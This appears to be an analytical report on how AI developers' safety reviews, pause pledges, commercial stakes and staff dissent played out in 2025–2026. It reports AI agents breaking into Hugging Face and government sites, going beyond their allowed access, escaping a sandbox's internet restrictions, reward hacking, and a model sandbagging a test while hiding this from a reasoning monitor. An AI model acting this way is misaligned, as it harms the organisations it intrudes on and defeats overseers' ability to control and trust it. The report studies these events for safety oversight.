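OpenAI released GPT-4.1, o3 and the GPT-4o update within eleven days in April 2025, so timing cannot explain why they were reviewed differently. None was rated High, but o3 had a system card and three outside evaluators, while the other two had no card. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 raised fewer new concerns because it was no more capable than o3, which would mean that review followed expected risk even below the High threshold. Review could also have followed publicity, since o3 was the flagship and a missing card would have embarrassed the company more.

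Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the same day and described both in one system card, so they score the same on report length and timing. But the company applied the ASL-3 safeguards only to Opus, the more capable model. The scores don't reflect this difference, which cannot be due to time or a change in company policy.

OpenAI's review of Astra became more intense after a warning sign. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from new test results that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then ran more evaluations, paused internal work that did not meet stricter safeguards, and settled on the Critical rating by 1 September. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the test results, because OpenAI was also responding to its models'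 attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both developments as reasons for the urgency.

Review may still be insufficient even where it has increased. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches and was the lead writer of the Astra card, resigned in 2026 and called for much slower and more careful planning, according to the newsletter thezvi.

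### When a rushed review lowers the rating

All these comparisons use the risk level that the developer assigned, which depends on the review itself. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, because more time or better prompting might reveal abilities that the testers missed. A hurried review is therefore more likely to underestimate a model's danger than to overestimate it. If the model is classified as low-risk as a result, its short review will later seem appropriate.

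This effect alone could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose that 100 models are all equally dangerous, and that each week of testing has a 30% chance of revealing it. Developers test half of them for one week and half for six. They will catch about 15 of the first 50 and 44 of the others. The models rated high-risk will have had 4.7 weeks of testing on average and those rated low-risk only 1.7, although the real risk was the same throughout. (The numbers are invented, and real models do differ in how dangerous they are.)

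One remedy is to sort releases by something fixed before the review starts, such as the computing power used in training. Another is to test low-rated models again after release and count how many were rated too low. Outsiders could do some of this, but developers do not always publish how much computing power they used, and outside testers rarely get versions without safeguards.

Developers can also shift the burden of proof by treating a model as dangerous until tests rule the danger out. A company that hurries then gets a higher risk rating and more safeguards, whereas it would get a lower rating if the model were presumed safe. Anthropic took this approach for Opus 4, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent and, in August 2026, for Astra. This is probably the best evidence that developers take more care as the stakes rise, because in each case they accepted costly safeguards without proof that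 they needed them. But these models already looked close to a threshold. OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution" and does not promise to do it every time. If a model's automated scores stay low, its Safety Advisory Group can still conclude that nothing more is needed.

Automated scores may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so deliberately. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this unprompted, though it reported no sign that Astra had. Astra's lower ratings, below Critical for biology and below High for speeding up AI research, are more vulnerable to this problem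 than its Critical rating for cyberattacks, which is fairly safe because a model can hide an ability far more easily than it can fake one.

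## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and the growth of commercial stakes

On 24 February 2026, nine months after applying ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not protect a more dangerous model well enough. By its own assessment, none of its models had reached the next set of thresholds. It acted early because it expected the pledge would soon cost a great deal and do little good.

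### The old pledge

Anthropic's original commitment was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. By May 2025 the promise was more detailed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready:

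1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a stopgap that gave the same protection, such as blocking some answers or storing the model on an isolated network.
2. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
3. Anthropic would also compare any new model in training with the one that needed protection. If the new model was at least as capable, the company would pause training until it had the required security.

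Only the security safeguards, which protect a model from theft, could delay training. Once they were in place, the company could continue training even if its misuse filters did not work yet. Anthropic had not written the safeguards for the next level, ASL-4, so nobody could predict how long a pause at that level would last.

The pledge was never unconditional. Under a footnote that readers could easily miss, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this seriously endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to act.

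### The new conditions for a delay

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the February rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) its most significant update yet. Under the policy, the company promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. That term at first meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

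- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

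Neither promise applies in a close race where one rival is careless. Yet Anthropic rewrote the policy with roughly that race in mind, because it fears that careless developers would set the pace of AI development if cautious ones stopped.

Anthropic's promise to delay applies only while it is well ahead of its rivals, which is when waiting would lose it the fewest customers. Waiting also shrinks the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to finish its safety argument, the promise would stop applying with three months of work left.

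The rewrite made one kind of approval stricter. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make most decisions about whether to go ahead. But if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve the report that contains it. Anthropic therefore added scrutiny to some of its gravest decisions even as it dropped its pledge to pause.

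Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. After readers asked for clarification, the April version confirmed that the company could still choose to pause. The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover. The Trust also gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

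Other revisions narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, which defines a highly capable model. In April Anthropic specified that AI must double the overall pace of progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown from other causes. Both changes fit the company's aim of having the threshold mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. But each also ruled out an interpretation under which a model might have met the threshold, and neither would have looked like a decision about whether to pause.

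The July version also requires unredacted Risk Reports to go to at least 200 employees, whereas they had gone to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributes the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth, but fewer people can now see all the evidence they would need to object.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic thought in 2023 that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other developers into acting together. Anthropic (2026) admits in its announcement of the new policy that this did not happen. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results. Meanwhile, the US government has turned towards competitiveness and growth.

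The safeguards for later levels also looked unattainable. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The company could have made the pledge easy to keep by defining the later safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the pledge's purpose.

Competition appears in nearly every account of the decision. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

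That explanation is both a commercial argument and a safety argument. A company that pauses development loses sales, and it also loses the chance to study the most advanced models and influence how others handle them. Anthropic stresses the loss of influence. An outsider can't easily tell which loss mattered more to the company, because both are reasons to continue.

Holden Karnofsky, an adviser to the Responsible Scaling Officer, worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on it. He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the later thresholds within two years. Meeting the requirements in that time would have meant pausing, perhaps for years, or tightening security so much that the effect was similar.

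He felt this when the company assessed its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable calls.

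Karnofsky was defending the rewrite, so he had a reason to emphasise how badly the old policy worked. But few insiders would volunteer that commercial consequences were influencing their employer's safety findings. If he is right, the pressure was greatest at the thresholds that would have triggered a pause, and it affected the test results that everyone else would have had to rely on.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another of its thresholds, the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. A subjective test gives people under pressure more room to reach a convenient answer.

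Karnofsky expects the new policy to make such findings more honest, because Anthropic can now report a high risk without automatically having to stop. That is plausible, but employees who object can no longer point to a broken promise and have to argue that going ahead is unwise.

### Who approved it, and whether anyone objected

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This rule was the same before and after the rewrite, so if Anthropic followed it, the directors approved dropping the pledge. The Trust could advise against the change but not veto it, though it appoints some of the directors. There is no public record of how the directors voted, what the Trust advised, or whether anyone on either body objected.

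The evidence about staff is nearly as thin. Karnofsky mentions a fair amount of discussion inside the company about the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals that replaced some of the old requirements. People wondered whether it would motivate the company as strongly now that missing a goal would not delay a model. He also says a common reaction to the rewrite was to accept it as necessary but feel sad about it, though he doesn't share that reaction. Neither amounts to an attempt to stop the change.

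In this case a senior safety adviser wanted the weaker promise and argued for it on safety grounds, whereas optimists picture safety staff opposing executives over a dangerous decision. Employees who disagreed would have had to argue against someone who had helped invent such policies. They also had no obvious channel for objecting, because Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covered only suspected breaches.

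So high stakes may produce little resistance if the people expected to resist don't think the decision is dangerous. Many may also have objected in private and lost, or won some of the stricter approval rules in return.

### What the critics replied

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and many now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. The *Wall Street Journal* attributed the change to competitive pressure, an account thezvi considers oversimplified but not wrong.

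The dispute continued in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use. One commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that his own writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses. The first commenter accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, but said the other employees had never described the pledge as depending on what rivals did.

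The critics are right that the escape clause does not justify the change. The clause applied only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic did not invoke it. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company had to invoke it. He decided against waiting partly because he expected that nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn to scrap commitments once they became inconvenient.

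On the other hand, the old policy allowed the board to approve changes at any time. One critic made the more damaging objection that, because Anthropic's leaders could always change the policy, a pause really depended on whether they thought it was a good idea. If so, the detailed thresholds gave outsiders less information about when the company would stop than they appeared to.

Another commenter was astonished that so few people had brought up money. The commenter wrote that Karnofsky, through his marriage, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, both stood to become billionaires when Anthropic listed its shares. Karnofsky says he cares about business costs only because ignoring them would set people against safety measures. A financial stake doesn't make his argument wrong, but it means readers should judge the argument on its merits and not on his word.

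Anthropic had also relaxed smaller commitments that were hard to keep. In its first year under the policy, it finished one round of tests three days late, disclosed this, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the relevant dangers did not depend on such thefts. On the day the model came out, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused it of weakening its promises.

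Each change had a defensible reason, but they suggest that Anthropic's conduct in small matters was a fair guide to its conduct in a large one. In both cases, it openly changed a commitment that was difficult to keep.

### Whether commercial stakes rise with safety stakes

Commercial and safety stakes are likely to rise together for some abilities. A model that can find flaws in well-defended software, or do the work of an AI researcher, is also a model many companies would pay for. The link is weaker for biological weapons, because few customers need the answers that Anthropic's filters block.

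The table pairs each event at a risk threshold with the nearest figure for annualised revenue (the run rate), which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Date | Developer | Event | Run rate | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology | Over $20 billion, reached during 2025 | Chief financial officer |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Found it harder to rule out that a model could replace a junior researcher | About $14 billion | Company figure |
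| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowed its threshold for automated AI research | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source, via Reuters |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra | Over $40 billion | Report in The Business Times |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Rated Astra Critical | Near $70 billion | Unnamed sources, via Axios |

OpenAI's last two figures are hard to reconcile, since they would mean growth of about 75% in under seven weeks. The figures may measure different things, or one may be wrong.

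Valuations rose as well. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a target valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic has raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion since the rewrite, and has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, a formal step towards selling its shares to the public. The Business Times described OpenAI, too, as heading towards a listing when it reported the company's August revenue.

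These figures show that the two kinds of stakes grew over the same period, but not that one grew because of the other. Almost everything at both companies was growing, including staff numbers. A better test would compare models from the same month to see whether the more dangerous ones earned more, but revenue figures usually cover the whole company.

Anthropic's own history is more informative, because the company faced two demands under the same policy. It complied with ASL-3, which had high safety stakes and imposed what Anthropic calls "reasonable costs" on its operations. The next levels had higher safety stakes but could have required a pause lasting years, and Anthropic removed the obligation before it came due. If safety stakes alone determined its conduct, the company should have been more committed to the later promise. Feasibility is a rival explanation, since Anthropic knew how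 to meet ASL-3 and doubted that anyone could meet the later standards. But the company could still have paused. It ruled that out because of what it would lose and because it believed that stopping alone would not make the world safer.

### What a month's delay could cost

Dividing the run rate by twelve gives a rough sense of the money involved:

- February 2026: $14 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $1.2 billion a month
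- End of July 2026: $65 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $5.4 billion a month

A month of Anthropic's revenue was therefore worth more than four times as much in July as in February, if Reuters' source was right.

These amounts are an upper limit on the sales Anthropic would lose during a one-month delay. They cover everything Anthropic sells, and most customers would keep paying for existing models while a new one was delayed. Some customers waiting for the new model would buy it a month later, so Anthropic would receive their money late instead of losing it. The loss in profit would also be smaller than the loss in revenue, because Anthropic would save the cost of the computing power used to serve the model. If a new model would have raised July's revenue by 10%, a month's delay would have cost about half a billion dollars in sales, before subtracting those savings.

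The calculation leaves out later losses. Customers might move to a rival during the delay and never return, and investors might value the company less. One per cent of a $965 billion valuation is almost $10 billion, or nearly two months of revenue at the July rate. For a company about to list its shares, a delay that worried investors could cost far more than the sales it postponed. A pause of a year or more would also differ in kind from a month's delay, because the older models would fall steadily further behind.

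### Weighing resistance against pressure

A small model makes it easier to compare growing resistance with growing commercial pressure. Suppose that a company keeps 70% of its minor safety promises. The odds of compliance are then 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) is about 0.85. Working in log-odds allows resistance to push compliance up and pressure to push it down without the result ever going above 100% or below zero:

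log-odds at high stakes = log-odds at low stakes + added resistance − added pressure

All the numbers here are made up to show how the comparison works, and none is an estimate for a real company.

- If resistance adds 1.5 and pressure subtracts 2.5, the log-odds fall to about −0.15, and the company complies about 46% of the time.
- If resistance adds 2.5 and pressure subtracts 1.5, they rise to about 1.85, and it complies about 86% of the time.
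- If both change by the same amount, compliance stays at 70%, however large the change is.

Someone who looked only at resistance in the 46% case would predict compliance of about 91%, because an extra 1.5 of resistance would produce that figure if pressure had not also grown. The petitions and warnings would be real, but at 46% the company's compliance would still be lower than it was for late reports.

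Nobody has measured pressure or resistance at an AI developer. Karnofsky's account suggests that pressure at Anthropic grew considerably near the later thresholds, but there is little visible sign that resistance grew too. Pressure doesn't always prevent a pause, though. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August 2026, when the old pledge no longer required it to.

The pressure may be weaker than the revenue figures imply, because safety failures cost money too. Since its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI has faced a lawsuit from California and had to interrupt its own work. If managers take such costs seriously, part of the commercial pressure favours caution. In the first example, reducing the added pressure from 2.5 to 1.5 would bring compliance back to 70%.

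Delaying a release almost certainly costs a company money right away, while a failure may never happen. For example, a delay might cost a company $2 billion, while releasing the model now carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion. The expected cost of the accident is only $1 billion, so a company that cared only about money would release the model. It would wait only if it put the chance of an accident above 10%. This calculation also leaves out the harm to people outside the company, which would be much of the total.

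A company loses less money by withholding a model when it has something else to sell, as OpenAI did when it held back a model in September 2026. It loses only the difference between what the new model would have earned and what its substitute earns. Having a substitute helps much less with a pause in training, because a company that stops training eventually runs out of newer models to offer.

Employees' equity complicates the model further because it links resistance to pressure. A release that adds billions to a company's value also adds to the wealth of the staff who might oppose it, just as a pending share sale gave OpenAI's employees a reason to want Altman back in 2023. If the added pressure of 2.5 in the first example also lowered resistance from 1.5 to 1, compliance would fall from 46% to about 34%.

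A listing could weaken that tie as well as strengthen it. Before a listing, employees may hold most of their wealth in shares they can't easily sell, and a public quarrel could reduce the price. Once they have sold enough to be financially secure, they can afford to lose their jobs. Staff may therefore have the most to lose by objecting in the months just before a listing.

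## Training pauses after the agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. By the end of September, OpenAI had twice stopped training its newest models, and Anthropic had halted some of its tests and training after finding that Claude models had also got into real computer systems. These halts are the closest developers have publicly come to acting on a pause trigger, but only one clearly followed from a published threshold.

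### The incidents, and how the companies learned of them

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July. Its models were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards when they compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company used only internally was mainly responsible.

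OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. It found out when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This does not establish whether anyone at OpenAI recognised the danger before July and could have objected to the test.

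Anthropic did not start reviewing its test records for similar failures until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from a misconfigured outside test environment. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, on 4 August. Meta has also disclosed incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

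On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing several more cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The cases did not appear to have exposed any non-public information. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

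### What stopped, and for how long

The table lists the halts the two companies have described, including two that began before the July attack. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning. Blank cells mean the information is unknown.

| Halt | Start in 2026 | Length | What stopped | What continued | Decided by | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL environments | April | About a month | All changes to the environments used for training | | Anthropic | Rebuilt system, new review of repaired environments |
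| Long-horizon model | Before July | | Internal use of one model built to work alone for long periods | | OpenAI | New safeguards, tested on replays of earlier failures |
| Research runs with tools | July | Varied | Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Runs without those tools | OpenAI | Case-by-case checks |
| RL training | July or August | Two weeks | RL on the latest models meant for release | Some other research | OpenAI | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring |
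| Largest planned RL run | By 18 August | Until 28 August | That run | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI | |
| Work on Astra | 7 August | Varied | Internal work below a new security standard | Work that met the standard | OpenAI | Moving each task to a more secure system |
| Cyber evaluations | July or August | Over by 31 August | Outside tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | | Anthropic | New monitoring and rules for testers |
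| Higher-risk RL environments | July or August | Several weeks, longer for some | Training of unreleased models in those environments | Lower-risk environments | Anthropic | New monitoring, manual review |
| Most capable models | 20–25 September | 6–11 days | Training, evaluation and use with tools | Security testing | OpenAI | Repairs and security testing |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the date for the largest run. On 18 August the company said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, but it is unclear how much it had gathered ten days later.

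OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It reported this on 23 October in a post called *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which counts from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped a single run. The company's incident report describes the wider pause as a later decision, and the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates that decision to 25 September. If that date is right, most of the affected work stopped for only six days.

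Neither company names the people who ordered any of these halts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. OpenAI has not disclosed whether either body did so in August or September.

### What brought the halts about

Anthropic took its earliest steps without being forced to by a public incident. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the task properly. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes in April and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

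That same month, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped work on most new features. This is the clearest case in 2026 of specialist staff interrupting other people's work. But Anthropic does not report any opposition to the effort, so the security team may have been carrying out a plan that management already supported.

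OpenAI also restricted its long-horizon model before the attack on Hugging Face became public. During monitored internal use, the model began taking actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its earlier tests. In one case it published work on a public website against its instructions. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it described the episode in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The paper mentions no threshold that required the suspension, so the decision looks like management judgement. It came after some unauthorised activity but before any serious harm that OpenAI has reported.

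Both companies had concentrated their precautions on work they considered especially risky. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and left some other runs that used tools unmonitored. Anthropic later acknowledged that its spring effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The summer's break-ins happened during evaluations. The extra precautions therefore gave less protection than they should have, because the companies had misjudged which work was high-stakes.

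The halts in July and August came after the harm. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models from using code and internet tools in research, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September OpenAI presented that pause as fulfilling a promise to slow or stop work whenever the safety risk became "unacceptable". The promise includes no test for what counts as unacceptable, so OpenAI had to decide for itself. Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it, so OpenAI could hardly have treated the matter as private.

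The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence that a rule written in advance can slow a developer down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that once OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for the model, its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company restricted a model that had not yet hurt anyone, but only 17 days after disclosing what other models had done.

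Work on Astra never stopped completely. Training and tests that met the new security standard continued, while a significant number of other tasks were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. A pause trigger may therefore set a new requirement that each project must meet before it restarts, rather than halt all work. That makes a pause less disruptive for the company, but it also gives every team a reason to argue that its own work qualifies.

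In September, OpenAI's own monitoring detected that an agent in a training run had bypassed restrictions on live internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. The safety case for the run had depended on the agent being unable to do this. OpenAI reported no damage to anyone outside the company, so this pause came closer than the August one to preventing harm.

Outside exposure may still have contributed. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites, while the company's report attributes it to the agent's escape on 20 September. Both accounts could be true. Engineers may have needed five days to understand what had gone wrong, or managers may have extended a narrow pause to all their most capable models because they feared bad publicity.

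Anthropic's training pauses in August came after harm had occurred and after OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the search that found Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's ordinary checks had not alerted it to them, and the company says its auditing before release gave no warning that its models were misaligned to this degree.

No public account attributes any of these halts to a staff objection. Many Anthropic employees signed a letter that summer calling for the industry to coordinate its pace, but Anthropic does not connect the letter with its own halts. Staff may have objected in private. The public accounts show monitoring, embarrassment and decisions by management, whereas the optimists expect much of the restraint to come from worried insiders.

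### The run that did not stop by itself

Five weeks before the September incident, OpenAI had set a deadline for responding to emergencies. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Forlini (2026) describes this as a requirement to pause immediately after the 30 minutes.

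On 20 September the run continued for about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That is about five times the half-hour limit. The alert may not have belonged to the category with that deadline, but the rule seems intended for events like this, in which an agent reached the internet from a run that was supposed to be offline.

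The run should have stopped automatically but did not. OpenAI's report says this caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it. Perhaps the reviewers thought the alert was less serious than it looked because the run was still going. The people involved lost two hours because they were unsure what the procedure required. They did not face a chief executive who wanted to carry on, and as far as is known, no colleague disputed the risk.

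A stop that depends on human judgement can also fail when reviewers dismiss correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes done this with warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have. By contrast, when the system Anthropic built for evaluations in August detects an agent trying to escape, it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. If the automatic part works, human confusion would delay the restart rather than the stop.

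OpenAI did act firmly once people understood the incident. It abandoned the model in that run for good, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour, and said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to examine the Hugging Face attack. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's 37-page report. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. The behaviour had emerged in May, and OpenAI had missed warnings in the weeks before the attack. The inquiry therefore excluded most of the period when someone could have prevented the attack, and outsiders depend on OpenAI's account of who knew what during that time.

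METR and Redwood also tried inspecting OpenAI from the inside. Each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and gave the company a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

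This scrutiny was much closer than any that followed a missing system card. But OpenAI had agreed to its terms, and the summary came out more than two months after the visit ended.

### Costly restraint, or a short response to bad publicity

Reinforcement learning on some or all of OpenAI's newest models was stopped for 25 of the 72 days between the company's disclosure on 21 July and the restart on 1 October, or about 35% of the period. This total includes the two-week pause and 11 days in September. Counting only six days in September lowers the share to 28%. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work. Someone who knew only that the company had published GPT-4o's system card 87 days late would probably not have predicted the pauses or the research delays.

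OpenAI's August pause applied to training and not to customers' use, as tbreak points out. The company kept selling its existing models, so most of its revenue was not at risk. The longest halts lasted weeks, whereas Anthropic had feared that its old pledge would require a pause of years. Weeks of delay are a sacrifice in a close race, but they are poor evidence about whether a company would accept a delay long enough to lose it.

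Observers disagreed about the August announcement. Gina Neff, who directs a technology policy centre at Cambridge, called it "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy to see it but said the follow-through would matter. OpenAI partly answered Neff's criticism in September, when it paused again after its new monitoring found a problem. But OpenAI still decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume, so her question about oversight remains open.

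Publicity had also put OpenAI under some commercial pressure to stop. A pause trigger met in a private test, with no victim or press coverage, would create less of that pressure.

Anthropic's measures in the spring are harder to explain this way, because nobody outside the company was watching. They are the strongest evidence here that a developer will give up a lot to reduce a danger it has found itself. But Anthropic published its account only in late August, when it needed to show that it had been careful. The measures also served its business, because training environments that reward cheating produce worse models, and better security protects the company's most valuable property from theft. A developer would get no such benefit from stopping a model that works and sells well.

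## The staff petition and resignations of 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers published a petition about the speed of AI development. Within about ten weeks, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had resigned and said publicly that their employers were being reckless. Far more people were speaking up than in June 2024, when thirteen signed the Right to Warn letter. The increase may reflect resistance growing with the stakes, but there were other reasons for more people to speak up, and the petition's signers did not ask any company to stop anything.

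### What the signatories asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

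The signatories asked for the tools to slow AI development, so people who disagreed about using them could all sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thinks the wording is deliberately ambiguous and praises it for attracting so many senior people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, accused the signatories of softening the danger. He compared them to engineers who expect a bridge may collapse and announce that it could greatly improve commutes.

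The petition had 1,134 signatories on launch day, according to a copy of the public list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about the petition. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, put it at 1,386 in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees had signed by then. They also credit Wang with coining the term "pacing".

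Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. That is probably too high, unless she meant only some kinds of staff. Andrew Trask divided the early signatures by the number of people LinkedIn listed at each company, and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. By his figures, the three companies had about 26,000 people in total, so even if all 1,386 signatories worked there, they would make up only about 5%. His figures are also rough, because LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind, including one at Google Cloud.

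### Whether signing was resistance

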